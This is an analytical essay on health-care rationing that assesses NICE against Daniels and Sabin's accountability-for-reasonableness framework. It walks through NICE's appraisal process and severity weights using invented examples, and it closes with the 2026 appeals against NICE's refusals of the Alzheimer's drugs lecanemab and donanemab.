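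In *Combining A4R and MCDA in priority setting for health* (2018), Daniels accepts that the condition is vague. He proposes combining it with multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a group picks the criteria for a decision, weights them and scores the options. A broad range of stakeholders would choose the criteria through discussion. This is an improvement because it makes a committee state what it is weighing, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. Daniels had warned in 2016 that weights taken from people's preferences may show only what a particular group happens to like.

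In a stricter reply, *Deliberative Democracy, Public Reason and the Allocation of Clinical Care Resources* (Badano, 2014) argues that when resources are scarce, an allocation is justified by reasons everyone can accept only if it minimizes the strongest complaint anyone could have. Only four of the values people usually propose pass this test: priority to the worst off, ability to benefit, the special importance of clinical care, and cost. Rarity and innovation fail, and so does cost-effectiveness analysis, because it adds up small benefits to many people.

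So the relevance condition can exclude a great deal, but only by taking sides. Eddy, who defended Oregon's formula and seems as fair-minded as anyone, would lose the argument about capped teeth before the committee met. Badano would probably accept this. His *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (2018) criticizes Daniels from the other direction, for leaving so much room for cost-effectiveness and for committees' intuitions. Perhaps no version of relevance is both precise and neutral.

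A committee could also meet all four conditions and still treat people unjustly. It might openly decide, after hearing appeals, to give the worst-off patients no priority. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid (2009) answers "not a clear yes" to whether the procedure leads to fair decisions, partly because Daniels never makes clear what standard of fairness it satisfies. Rid thinks the procedure determines what is fair within limits that justice sets beforehand, and that the conditions need more detail. Daniels can reply that his account already rules out discrimination and lets people reopen a bad decision. That reply deals with a committee that disfavors a race, but not with one that neglects the very sick, unless he adds priority for the very sick to the limits. The case that the procedure makes decisions legitimate is therefore stronger than the case that it makes them fair.

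None of the four conditions guarantees that the people affected will take part in the decision, and those who do may have little influence. In the study that Daniels discussed in 2000, the one lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. By 2016 he also worried that companies would capture the discussion, that charismatic speakers would sway it, and that the process could become a "fig leaf" for whoever held power. He and Sabin had never said that their conditions were sufficient, and they were open to adding others.

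The hardest people to include are the unidentified patients who lose out when a rationing body approves a treatment. Charlton and DiStefano note that nearly all appeals against NICE concern refusals or restrictions. The NHS could speak for these patients, but it has challenged NICE only over decisions that put a heavy burden on its budget or staff. An official assigned to argue their case would help somewhat, but would have no constituents to complain if they did the job badly.

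### Testing NICE against its own standard

NICE is a good test case because it has said that it follows accountability for reasonableness. To see whether it did, Charlton analyzed 32 policy documents from 1999 to 2018, then interviewed eight people who had taken part in NICE's work or watched it closely, including a committee chair, a board member and an industry representative.

The documents show rules gradually replacing judgement. NICE's first manual had eight pages of substance, while the two in use at the time of the study had 139 between them. In its early years NICE gave its committees broad ethical principles, which it developed with a Citizens Council drawn from the public. The council had not met since 2015, and committees increasingly worked from specific rules. For example, when NICE began a separate program for very rare diseases in 2013, it left the committee to judge value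 for money without a threshold. In 2017 it set a threshold of £100,000 per QALY and let each QALY count for up to three times as much if the drug gave a patient 30 or more QALYs. The manual gave no basis for these numbers.

Rules make it more likely that similar patients get similar treatment. Charlton acknowledges this, and one interviewee said that stricter requirements had improved the evidence manufacturers send in. But rules miss differences that matter. Under the end-of-life rules, a drug that added three months of life got the same special treatment as one that added five years. Committees could depart from a rule in theory, but doing so to refuse a drug would have invited an appeal. One interviewee described the committee's part as a "rubber stamping exercise". Members still examined the evidence, but the rules had already settled the value judgements.

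This also weakens publicity. NICE ignores a drug's effect on economic productivity, a value judgement that some people would dispute. Charlton found it 45 pages into a 95-page technical manual, where NICE presented it as a technical requirement. Anyone could read it, but few people would know to look for it there. The designers of an AI adviser could hide a value judgement in the same way without meaning to.

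NICE had also become more willing to accept weak evidence. Until 2006, independent academics reviewed all the research on a drug. After that, most appraisals relied on the manufacturer's submission, which academics only checked. From 2016, a cancer drug needed only "the prospect of" adding three months of life to qualify for the higher limit. An interviewee said that the benefit of the doubt always went to "the patient in front of you". Charlton concludes that the burden of proof had moved from the manufacturer to the committee.

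This study examined written policy, so it can't show how committees actually decided. One person coded the documents, and the account of motives rests on a few interviews. However, NICE's own manuals contain the changes to the rules and don't give reasons for them. NICE could have given the reasons in 2020, when it published a new statement of its principles. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK’s National Institute*, found that the statement took much of its content from the 2008 version and did not fully acknowledge or explain what had changed since.

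Charlton and DiStefano later asked whether NICE's values were consistent. They coded 20 policy documents in force at the end of 2021 and found 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more specific standards. They then tried to fit these together so that each supported the others, a method philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium.

The broad values of fairness, reasonableness, lawfulness, legitimacy and health supported one another, but there were problems in the details. NICE says it cares about opportunity cost but sets its threshold above the best estimates of it. It gives several groups of patients priority without a principle that connects them. It tells committees to be cautious about weak evidence but also has schemes for funding drugs with weak evidence. It supports innovation, partly to help the British economy, even where this may reduce the population's health.

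NICE's end-of-life rules contained an inconsistency that is particularly hard to defend. They let NICE count a QALY for a dying cancer patient as up to 1.7 QALYs and approve a new drug on that basis. The money for the drug might come from a palliative care ward, where the patients were also dying of cancer, but NICE counted their losses at the ordinary rate. If a dying person's health is worth more, it should be worth more on the ward too. Supporting the drug industry would explain the difference, but NICE would then have to justify that reason as fair to the patients on the ward.

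Consistency is a limited test because, as Charlton and DiStefano concede, a body could be perfectly consistent and immoral. An inconsistent policy might also be a reasonable democratic compromise between groups that want different things. They answer that NICE would then have to say so, since it has promised to publish its reasons. The documents they studied date from before NICE changed its methods in January 2022, so some of the details are now out of date.

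### The case for leaving tradeoffs partly hidden

Some scholars think Daniels and Sabin ask for too much openness. The classic argument is in *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, which examines scarcities that force a society to act against values it holds dear, such as the belief that life has no price. A society first decides how much of a scarce thing to provide and then who gets it. Separating these decisions makes them easier to bear, because whoever chooses among kidney patients can treat the number of dialysis machines as fixed, even though someone also chose that number. Societies also hand such choices to bodies like juries, which give no reasons. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that every method eventually offends some important value, so societies move from one method to another. They thought concealment had a drawback too, since honesty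 was one of the values at stake.

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get dialysis, partly by judging their worth to the community. The choices became notorious, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. Once people could see that patients were being chosen this way, they preferred to spend enough money to avoid the choice. Governments can do that for one treatment, but they can't afford to do it for every treatment.

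The sociologist David Mechanic made a more practical case in the *British Medical Journal* in 1995. He argued that explicit rules cannot account for the differences between patients, while doctors with some discretion can adjust as an illness develops. He also argued that open refusals create conflict, because the people refused will organize and politicians will find it hard to keep refusing them. David Hunter, a British scholar of health policy, also preferred to leave much of the rationing to clinicians in *Desperately Seeking Solutions* (1997).

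NICE's history partly supports Mechanic's view. In 2008 it refused several drugs for late-stage cancer, and after public and political protest it introduced the end-of-life rules. In 2010 it provisionally refused a drug for osteosarcoma, a rare childhood bone cancer. NICE was discounting future health by 3.5% a year, so a healthy year 50 years away counted as only 0.18 of a year now. This made a drug that saved children look like poor value. After more protest, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5% for treatments with large and lasting benefits, which raised the figure to 0.48. The critics may well have had the better argument about discounting, but NICE did not consult its Citizens Council until several months after the change.

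Defenders of explicit choice reply on both moral and practical grounds. Badano argues that agencies that allocate care have coercive power over people, and that equal respect for those people requires open and reasoned decisions, even if openness causes trouble. The practical reply is that hidden rationing has its own biases. The discretion that Mechanic valued can favor whoever complains most effectively as well as respond to a patient's needs. Gray describes NHS atlases that compared spending on the same kinds of care in different parts of England. Even after the compilers dropped the top five and bottom five areas, the highest-spending areas usually spent at least one and a half times as much as the lowest. Gray thinks the main cause was probably that some clinicians had lobbied better than others over the previous 40 years.

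Daniels proposes a middle course in which a health system doesn't have to state all its principles in advance, as the early commissions tried to, but does have to give its reasons when it decides. This seems right for general policies, such as whether to fund a drug, but it is less convincing for the hundreds of small decisions a doctor makes in a week, where Mechanic's argument is strongest.

### Whether people accept the result

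Mechanic predicted how people would react to open refusals, while Badano argued about what agencies owe them. Writers use the word "legitimacy" for both. As a moral standard, legitimacy concerns whether the people who lose have good reason to accept a decision. Perceived legitimacy is whether they, or the public, actually accept it, which researchers can measure. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* (Assor and Greenberg, 2022) used press articles, court rulings and parliamentary debates to study the standing of the committee that advises on Israel's list of covered services. *Rationing cancer treatment* (Feiring and Wang, 2018) studied how Norwegian cancer doctors saw their government's refusals of new drugs.

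Such studies cannot show that a decision deserves acceptance. People may approve of a procedure because they know little about it, or because it disadvantages a group they dislike. Daniels thinks surveys may be the main way to measure gains in legitimacy, but he asks what to conclude if the people who see a decision as fairer also hold racist or misogynist views.

It is also unclear whether meeting the four conditions makes people more likely to accept a decision. When a group of Chinese health ministers asked Daniels whether the process "worked", he thought it was too soon to tell, because studies had checked only whether institutions met the conditions, not what happened when they did. Gray believes people will accept a decision if they see that its makers listened to everyone affected and tried to exclude bias. But the Center for Global Development's *Hard Choices in Priority-Setting*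 (2019) argues that public outcry, media coverage and court cases over excluded treatments suggest value for money is not enough to win people over.

Publishing reasons may therefore expose a rationing body to attack without making it any more popular. Daniels answers that people learn about limits over time by seeing the reasons for real decisions. This is plausible, but little evidence supports it. A better answer may be that protest doesn't show that a decision was illegitimate, because a patient can have good reason to accept that a refusal was fairly made and still fight it as hard as they can.

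Public acceptance doesn't show that a rationing body is fair, either. Charlton and DiStefano asked why people still accept NICE's decisions despite the inconsistencies they found. They give NICE credit for its independent committees and relative openness, but also note that few people know its methods in detail and that 84% of its appraisals since 2000 had led to at least partial or temporary approval. Approvals also rarely meet organized opposition, because the patients who lose out as a result don't know it. If this is right, NICE's public standing depends partly on the kind of concealment that Calabresi and Bobbitt described.

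## How England's NICE turns a calculation into a recommendation

Before 1999, an NHS patient's chance of getting an expensive new drug depended partly on their address. Local health authorities decided what to buy, so one might pay for beta interferon, a drug for multiple sclerosis, while its neighbor refused. The press called this the postcode lottery. The government created NICE in 1999 to replace these local decisions with national ones, and hoped it would also speed up the spread of treatments that worked. Ministers also gained some protection from blame, since a panel of experts would now announce the refusals.

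NICE is best known for its calculation, but it doesn't base recommendations on that alone. In a manual last updated in March 2026, NICE (2022) tells its committees that no precise cost per QALY makes a treatment automatically acceptable or unacceptable. People have to debate the number first, and then what to recommend in light of it.

### One appraisal from start to finish

The invented drug costs an extra £30,000 and adds 0.5 QALY per patient. To appraise it, NICE would first write a scope, which sets out which patients the appraisal will cover, what it will compare the drug with and which outcomes matter. Companies, doctors and patient groups can comment on a draft of the scope.

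The manufacturer then has 56 days to send in its evidence, according to NICE's *Developing the guidance*. The evidence includes a working economic model, often a spreadsheet, that predicts what will happen to patients with and without the drug. The company's medical director must sign a statement that it has disclosed all the relevant trial data.

An external assessment group, usually a university team, examines the model in detail. It can question the company, change assumptions it finds implausible and run the model again. Suppose the company assumes that the drug keeps working after patients stop taking it, which raises the gain to 0.75 QALY and gives a cost of £40,000 per QALY. The assessment group thinks the benefit stops with the treatment, so it estimates £60,000 per QALY. The trial ended too early to show which assumption is right.

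The committee meets online, and the public can watch the first part. A few members present the evidence, doctors and patients with experience of the disease help to interpret it, and the company answers questions. Then everyone leaves except the committee and NICE's staff. The members look at confidential prices and agree a recommendation, normally by consensus, while the staff take no part in the decision.

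If the committee approves the drug as the company proposed, NICE can go straight to a final draft. It normally consults on an earlier draft only when the committee wants to refuse the drug, restrict it more than the company and experts suggested, or ask for more data. Companies, patient groups and the public then have 28 days to comment, and the committee usually meets again. This consultation protects patients who might lose the drug. But approvals usually reach the final draft without it, so the patients who will lose other care to fund the drug are at a disadvantage well before the appeal stage, because nobody is invited to object on their behalf.

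A provisional refusal also opens a negotiation, so some refusals that look final in a headline may still change. After the first meeting, the company can have seven days to say whether it accepts the committee's assumptions and will offer a bigger discount. If the invented drug's extra cost fell from £30,000 to £17,500, its cost per QALY would fall to £35,000, and the chair could decide against a second meeting.

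After the committee agrees on a final draft, senior staff check that the draft answers the question set in the scope, and the company or patient groups can appeal. If NICE publishes a positive recommendation, the NHS normally has three months to start funding the drug.

### What the committee adds to the calculation

A cost per QALY always compares a treatment with something else, and the committee has to choose that comparator. Suppose some hospitals already give these patients an old, cheap drug that isn't licensed for their disease. It costs £5,000 more than usual care and adds 0.3 QALY. Compared with the old drug, the new one costs £25,000 more and adds 0.2 QALY, or £125,000 per QALY. NICE lets committees use an unlicensed drug as the comparator if it is established practice, but the committee has to judge whether use in a few hospitals counts.

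The committee also has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. NICE tells members to be more cautious when the evidence is weak, and to want more certainty when a treatment will take a larger share of the NHS's resources. They can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for children and for complex new technologies, where good trials are hard to run. For some promising medicines, they can recommend temporary funding for up to five years while the NHS and the company collect better data. To decide whether to believe the £40,000 or the £60,000 estimate for the invented drug, members still have to judge whether the biology, the doctors' experience and the trial make a lasting benefit plausible.

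In 2022 NICE replaced its special limit for drugs at the end of life with extra weight for severe disease. NICE (2022) argued that there was evidence that society valued helping people with very severe diseases, but none that it valued treatment at the end of life over other treatment. To measure severity, NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect. The difference is the absolute shortfall, and dividing it by the general population's figure gives the proportional shortfall.

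NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.85. It multiplies them by 1.7 if the absolute shortfall is at least 18 or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.95. If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

| Patients | QALYs expected without the disease | QALYs expected with current care | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
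|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older group | 8 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Younger group | 22 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| Younger group, slightly better prognosis | 22 | 4.1 | 17.9 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

*Invented patients, with NICE's current cutoffs.*

With a weight of 1.7, the invented drug's 0.5 QALY counts as 0.85, and its cost falls from £60,000 to about £35,300 per weighted QALY. With a weight of 1.2, the cost is £50,000. So for the younger group, a difference of a tenth of a QALY in the estimated prognosis could decide whether the drug has a realistic chance of being recommended. NICE based the cutoffs on budgets rather than directly on public views about severity. It set them so that the average weight per decision would roughly match the average under the old rules, which kept the change from taking more resources from other patients.

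NICE does make committees consider the health lost because of the weighting. They see the drug's net health benefit, which is the QALYs it brings minus the QALYs the same money could buy elsewhere, both with and without the weight. At £35,000 per QALY, the invented drug's net benefit is 0.5 − 0.857, a loss of about 0.36 QALYs per patient. The 1.7 weight shrinks this to almost nothing. However, NICE calculates the loss at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. At the health department's figure of £15,000, the loss is 1.5 QALYs per patient, so committees see a much smaller loss than the government's own estimate implies.

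### How often NICE approves treatments

NICE rarely refuses outright, despite its reputation. NICE's *Technology appraisal data* records 1,443 recommendations since March 2000, of which 85% were positive. In slides on its plans for 2026, NICE (2025) said it approves 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year.

NICE's own figures make its approval rate look somewhat higher because they count restricted approvals as positive and leave out medicines for which the manufacturer never submitted evidence. *A review of 25 years of National Institute of Health and Care* (2024) examined 885 appraisals of medicines up to February 2024. NICE recommended 42% of the medicines without restriction and another 31% for only some of the patients covered by the license. It refused 11%, and the manufacturer submitted no evidence for 12%.

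Unrestricted approvals fell from 95% in NICE's first four years to 28% in the four years to 2024, while restricted approvals rose from 5% to 39% and missing submissions from none to 20%. The review could not establish why companies did not make submissions. Some may have expected a refusal, or a price they didn't want to accept. *An Analysis of NICE's Optimised Decisions from 2015 to 2024*, by the health economics research organization OHE, found restrictions in 47% of recent positive decisions, up from 32% in 2015. Patients outside the permitted group may see little difference between a restricted approval and a refusal.

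### Deliberation and its cheaper substitutes

NICE's process involves so much discussion that its different kinds are easy to confuse. Culyer (2009), a health economist and NICE's first vice-chair, compared deliberation with consulting and commenting. In May 2026 Küçükuncular and Culyer distinguished all three from an algorithm. They also asked when deliberation is worthwhile and how to tell whether it had led to a better decision.

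An appraisal contains something like each of the four. The severity table is an algorithm, because anyone who puts in the same shortfall gets the same weight. NICE consults when it asks doctors and patient groups for evidence before the meeting, and again when it invites comments on a published draft. In both cases people give their views, and somebody else decides what to do with them. The committee members deliberate when they have to answer each other, reach a conclusion together and give reasons for it.

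Deliberation takes a whole committee's time and makes patients wait, so NICE lets a few members decide some low-risk appraisals outside a formal meeting. It first considers how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, how complex the evidence is, and how the shortcut would affect openness and consistency. These conditions are sensible. A full discussion is hardly needed for a cheap copy of an approved drug, and seems most worthwhile when it could change the answer because the evidence is disputed, the cost is near the limit or the values conflict.

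Estimates of how much deliberation improves the answer are mostly conjecture, because NICE doesn't run the same appraisal with and without a discussion. Cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicts 82% of the decisions NICE published up to the end of 2011. This doesn't show that the discussion adds little, because much of the committee's work goes into settling the cost per QALY itself.

Disagreement with other countries doesn't show that NICE was wrong either. Canada's equivalent body favored 31% of the 94 drugs that NICE had refused, but it may have faced different prices and had different priorities. A better test is to check whether later data justified the committee's doubts about the drugs given temporary funding. Another would be to give the same papers to two committees and see whether they agree. Neither test would show that the committee had the right values, though the second might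 show how much a recommendation depends on who sits on the committee.

### Who supplies the values

NICE's committee members are not elected or chosen to represent the public's morals. In 2002 NICE announced a Citizens Council to advise it on general ethical questions. Gulland (2002), in *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients*, reported that its 30 members would receive £150 a day, meet for three days twice a year and have no say over individual treatments. Patients attacked it as a "toothless tiger", and the head of the Patients Association called it a token gesture. As NICE describes it, members discussed a question that NICE had set, and the board received a report on their answer.

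The NICE Citizens Council considered whether NICE should follow the rule of rescue. The council's *Rule of rescue* records that members found the term too vague and discussed "exceptional cases" instead. Six of the 27 members opposed any exceptions because the NHS has a duty to groups as well as individuals. The other 21 thought NICE should apply the rule in certain exceptional cases.

NICE declined to adopt the rule anyway. It was entitled to, since the Council only advised, and the patients who would have lost care to fund the exceptions had no seat on it. But the Council's members had spent days on the question and knew that money was limited, so their view deserved more weight than an opinion poll. NICE also came to accept some of what they wanted. Its end-of-life rules and its higher limit for very rare diseases both favor small groups of patients in desperate situations, whatever principle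 NICE gives for them.

Now that the Council no longer meets, NICE takes advice on social values from its board, its advisory bodies and NICE Listens, a program of discussions with the public. NICE has sometimes resisted the government on social values. HSJ's *NICE rejects drug policy that 'values pensioners less'* reported that NICE turned down a government proposal to consider the benefit patients might bring to society.

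Anyone can comment on proposed changes to the manual, but most comments come from the industry. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* shows that companies and consultancies made 66% of the comments in autumn 2025, and trade bodies made another 15%. Charities and members of the public made 7%. Companies know the manual better than almost anyone, and their comments can still be valid, but this imbalance makes an open consultation a poor way to find out what the public values.

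The public's most direct influence is through the weights that turn states of health into QALYs. NICE has been using weights from the 1990s, but ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) reports that NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a new set. To produce the new weights, researchers asked roughly 1,200 members of the public to judge different states of health. NICE expects such studies to use a representative sample and to make people choose between options, which Oregon's telephone survey did not.

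The change could greatly affect some patients. NICE reports that in a test on 39 past decisions, cancer medicines became better value under the new weights, while results for other medicines were mixed. Treatments that improve life without lengthening it became worse value, with their cost per QALY rising by an average of 59%, which NICE acknowledges is substantial.

Suppose, for example, that the old survey gave an illness a weight of 0.5 and the new one gives it 0.6, because people now think it is less bad. A drug that keeps someone with the illness alive for another year used to gain 0.5 QALY and now gains 0.6. A drug that relieves the symptoms, raising the weight to 0.8, used to gain 0.3 QALY a year and now gains only 0.2, so its cost per QALY rises by half even though neither the drug nor its price has changed.

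The new survey is probably a better measure of what the British public thinks, and an independent team checked the data and the modeling. But most respondents have to imagine the illnesses, as respondents in Oregon did. Someone with chronic pain might reasonably ask why their treatment should become harder to get because strangers have changed their opinion of chronic pain. NICE can answer that the public pays for the NHS and that anyone could become one of its patients, which is a reasonable argument but still a value judgement.

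### What happened after two refusals

In August 2008 NICE provisionally refused four drugs for advanced kidney cancer, including sunitinib. It accepted that they could help patients but judged that they cost too much for the benefit they gave. Patients told their stories to reporters, charities protested, and a group of cancer specialists attacked the decision in a letter to the *Sunday Times*. Much of the press described the drugs as life-saving, although sunitinib typically held the cancer back for some months and very rarely cured anyone. A patient with a young family could still explain to a reporter what those months meant. Reporters could not interview the patients NICE was trying to protect, because nobody could identify who would lose care if the money went to these drugs.

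NICE brought in its end-of-life rules within months and approved sunitinib in March 2009, after the manufacturer agreed to supply the first course free. That August it refused the other three drugs as first treatments for the disease. The campaign had changed the rules for everyone, but NICE still applied them to each drug separately. Although the general rule came from a protest by the people who stood to gain, it was better than a quiet exception for sunitinib because other people could criticize it, as they later did.

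The severity weighting drew a similar protest, but NICE kept it. In 2024 NICE refused trastuzumab deruxtecan, sold as Enhertu, for a type of advanced breast cancer. The committee gave the drug's QALYs a weight of 1.2, while the old end-of-life rules might have allowed 1.7. The charity Breast Cancer Now campaigned for the drug and against the new weighting. NICE's board promised research into how the public wants it to value medicines for severe conditions, with results more than two years away. In ABPI's *Government must free NICE to unlock access to medicines for severe conditions*, a director of the trade body complained that earlier instructions about changing its methods had constrained NICE.

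The board committed to finding out what the wider public wanted before deciding whether to change the rule, although patients with breast cancer could not wait two years for a survey. After the protest over the children's bone cancer drug, NICE had changed its discounting first and consulted its Citizens Council later. If the research shows that people want more weight for such patients, NICE will have a better reason to change the rule than bad publicity.

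### AI-generated evidence and NICE's own use of AI

Companies can use AI to search the medical literature, analyze patient records and build the economic models they send to NICE. In its August 2024 position statement, *Use of AI in evidence generation*, NICE asks them to use AI only where it brings demonstrable value, and to explain why they are using it. NICE lists biased algorithms, weaker human oversight and methods that non-experts cannot follow among the risks. It wants AI to supplement human work rather than replace it. Companies must justify evidence produced with AI as they would any other evidence.

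NICE is also adopting AI in its own work. It has published 17 evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023 and plans to expand its use of the technology in 2026/27. Its HTA Lab, which works on new methods, has tested generative AI on the economic models behind appraisals. NICE expects this work to help it assess models that companies build with AI and to support some of its own modeling. It plans to add the lab's early principles of good practice to the position statement. Its separate statement of intent commits NICE to providing guidance on AI evidence, evaluating AI products thoroughly and exploring AI for internal work. None of these commitments would replace the committee with AI.

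An AI system can still shape a decision without making it. If it wrongly excludes an unfavorable trial from a literature search, the committee may deliberate carefully but with incomplete evidence. *Pre-deliberative contestability for AI in health technology assessment* (2026), a review of research and governance documents from 2018 to March 2026, argues that bodies like NICE have no AI-specific way for people to challenge AI output before it reaches a committee.

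NICE's ordinary checks cover part of this gap. The assessment group can question the company and rerun its model, and companies and patient groups can ask for a working copy if they sign a confidentiality agreement. These checks work well for a spreadsheet, where a reader can trace a result back to an assumption, but less well for an AI system's thousands of small judgements about which studies to include. A reviewer could still repeat a sample of those judgements by hand. If the assessment group relied on a similar AI system, it might also miss the same trial. And because NICE normally consults only on refusals and restrictions, an error that made a drug look better than it was could lead to an approval without the public seeing a draft.

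## Appealing a refusal: the Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab

In June 2025 NICE refused two Alzheimer's drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, for the third time. Their manufacturers, Eisai and Eli Lilly, appealed, and after hearings on 13 and 14 January 2026 a panel upheld part of each appeal. One of its findings concerned a procedural fault, and another a value judgement in the economic model.

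### The rules of an appeal

NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) allows appeals on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence it received. Unfairness refers only to procedure, so nobody can appeal on the ground that refusing a drug is unfair to patients. To count as unreasonable, the recommendation has to be "obviously and unarguably wrong, illogical", or fail to make sense.

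Only consultees, the organizations and experts with a formal part in the appraisal, can appeal. They include the manufacturer, national patient and carer groups, professional bodies, the health department and parts of the NHS. Under the 2023 rules, they have 15 working days from the final draft to appeal. One of NICE's non-executive directors then rejects any points that fall outside the permitted grounds or are not arguable.

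A panel of five hears the rest. Its members are a second non-executive director of NICE, someone from the health service, someone from the life sciences industry, a lay member, and a chair from either the health service or the patients' side. None of them has worked on the guidance. NICE draws them from a pool that the health secretary approves.

If the panel upholds a point, it can send the guidance back to the committee or ask for changes to the text. It can't recommend the drug itself, and it normally doesn't consider new evidence. NICE's reason is that an appeal can't repeat the long process of gathering evidence, consulting and hearing experts that a committee relies on. Another good reason is that a panel that decided afresh would give the losing side a second chance to win the whole argument, and that side nearly always wants the drug recommended. The drawback is that an appellant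 can win and still get the same refusal many months later.

### Why NICE refused the drugs

In trials, the drugs delayed the progression from mild to moderate Alzheimer's by four to six months, according to NICE's *Final draft guidance finds benefits of 2 Alzheimer's treatments remain too small*. NICE's committee accepted that the delay would matter to patients, who might keep driving and socializing for longer and need less help from their families. But it judged the benefit too small to justify the cost and noted the lack of long-term evidence. It also warned that funding the drugs could displace other services that do patients a lot of good.

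Much of the cost of these drugs comes from giving them to patients. Patients on lecanemab need an infusion every two weeks and frequent brain scans to check for swelling or bleeding, according to pharmaphorum's *Germany agrees price for Alzheimer's drug Leqembi* (2026). Patients on donanemab need an infusion every four weeks.

### Four days to check a cost estimate

The NHS did not yet provide these infusions, so any figure for their cost was an estimate. NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) records that Lilly used the cost of a simple chemotherapy infusion, £207.39. NHS England, which runs the health service, argued that these drugs were harder to prepare and more likely to cause reactions, and that the patients might have more complex needs. The committee eventually accepted NHS England's figure of £432.

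The difference is about £225 per infusion. Eisai also based its estimate on simple chemotherapy, so if its figure was close to Lilly's, the difference is about £5,800 a year for a patient on lecanemab. At £35,000 per QALY, the drug would have to give that patient another 0.17 QALY a year to offset that.

The companies and NICE had asked NHS England how it reached its estimate, but NICE cannot compel NHS England to answer. The explanation arrived only four working days before the committee's third meeting, along with a workbook that Lilly said contained hundreds or thousands of cost codes. Lilly later hired a specialist company, which took 58 hours to check the codes. Lilly said that some of them were inappropriate and that NHS England had counted inflation twice.

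NICE's staff had a reasonable defense. They said the document only explained an estimate the companies had already seen, that companies usually get five days, and that neither company had asked to postpone the meeting. According to NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), they also told the panel that lecanemab would have cost too much per QALY using either side's figure.

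The panel noted that the committee could not settle on a cost at its second meeting but chose NHS England's figure at its third, when it had the document. The panel concluded that the document had been decisive and that the trouble of moving a meeting did not outweigh fairness to the companies.

This was probably right, even if more time alone would not have changed the recommendation. An appraisal has many disputed inputs, and an error in one can look harmless while the others stay fixed. If the committee gave more weight to carers and the company cut its price, £225 per infusion might well decide the case.

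However, the panel dismissed a related complaint that the committee had not given adequate reasons for preferring NHS England's figure. The panel accepted that NHS England had not itemized its costs and that neither the companies, the committee nor the external assessors could fully check them. But it noted that NHS England would be paying, and thought readers of the guidance could understand why the committee had chosen NHS England's estimate. These are mostly reasons to trust NHS England, and they do little to show that its figure is correct. Officials could defend an AI adviser's estimate in the same way, but their defense would be weaker because the AI system would not be paying.

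### How the model valued carers

A drug that slows Alzheimer's also helps the patient's carers, so the committee included carers' quality of life in its calculation, which is unusual. It used answers from a large study of carers called GERAS to EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression.

In the committee's figures, a carer's quality of life was 0.80 when the patient had mild Alzheimer's and 0.76 when the disease was severe. Nick Fox, a neurologist who spoke for Lilly, found this small drop implausible. Someone with mild disease can often still drive and look after grandchildren, while someone with severe disease may be incontinent, paranoid or unable to speak. Yet the share of carers in the study who reported perfect health was 37.8% when the disease was mild and 38.6% when it was severe.

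Both companies preferred studies based on vignettes, which are short descriptions of a carer's life that other people value. Lilly's vignettes and the external assessors' version of them both gave a drop of about 30% in carers' quality of life between mild and severe disease. The committee's figures gave a drop of 5%. The appeal decision repeatedly gives this smaller drop as 0.04%, which confuses 0.04 on the quality-of-life scale with a percentage. The error makes the drop look more than a hundred times smaller. The panel used the wrong figure in its questions to NICE, but not in its conclusion.

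Suppose a drug delays severe dementia by six months. On the committee's figures, one carer gains 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 QALY. The committee assumed 1.8 carers per patient, partly to make up for any underestimate, which raises the gain to 0.036. If a carer's quality-of-life score instead fell by 30% from 0.80, a single carer would gain 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 QALY. At £35,000 per QALY, the benefit to carers would then justify spending £4,200 per patient, compared with £1,260 on the committee's figures.

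NICE prefers EQ-5D because people answer the same questions whatever their disease, which makes treatments easier to compare. NICE's staff argued that the vignettes also captured losses that were not strictly to health, such as less time to oneself, trouble at work, or having to take over the driving. Whether the NHS should spend its budget on sparing people those losses is a value judgement, and the choice of questionnaire had largely settled it.

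The panel found it "illogical" to keep using EQ-5D when the committee knew that it grossly underestimated the effect on carers, and did not think that assuming 1.8 carers corrected for this. But the panel also dismissed Lilly's complaint that NICE had not properly explained the difference between health-related quality of life and quality of life in general. It reasoned that NICE's manual made it clear enough that health-related quality of life meant the things EQ-5D measures. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because if EQ-5D defines which effects count, it can't leave any of them out. Perhaps the panel thought EQ-5D asked about the right things too crudely, so that a carer's growing anxiety did not change the score.

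The panel was probably right that the committee's figures hardly changed when they should have, possibly because the carers who were struggling most had already moved their relatives into care homes and so dropped out of the figures for people living at home. The vignettes were not clearly better, since they depend on people imagining a life they may never have led. The panel did not say which figures the committee should use instead.

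Counting carers more generously could also harm other patients. People who lose services when the NHS funds a new drug have carers too, but the usual estimate of opportunity cost, which starts from deaths, makes no separate allowance for them. If NICE counts carers more generously only on the new drug's side, it will bias the comparison toward the drug.

### The other complaints

The same five people heard both appeals. They upheld two of Eisai's seven points and four of Lilly's seven.

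| Complaint | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to answer the infusion cost document | Upheld | Upheld |
| Unreasonable figures for carers' quality of life | Upheld | Upheld |
| No chance to answer criticism of long-term data | Not heard | Upheld |
| No analysis that included unpaid care | Not heard | Upheld |
| Poor reasons for rejecting the company's infusion cost | Dismissed | Dismissed |
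| Unreasonable list of harms outside the model | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Unclear line between health and quality of life | Not heard | Dismissed |
| Inconsistent treatment of data on disease progression | Dismissed | Not heard |
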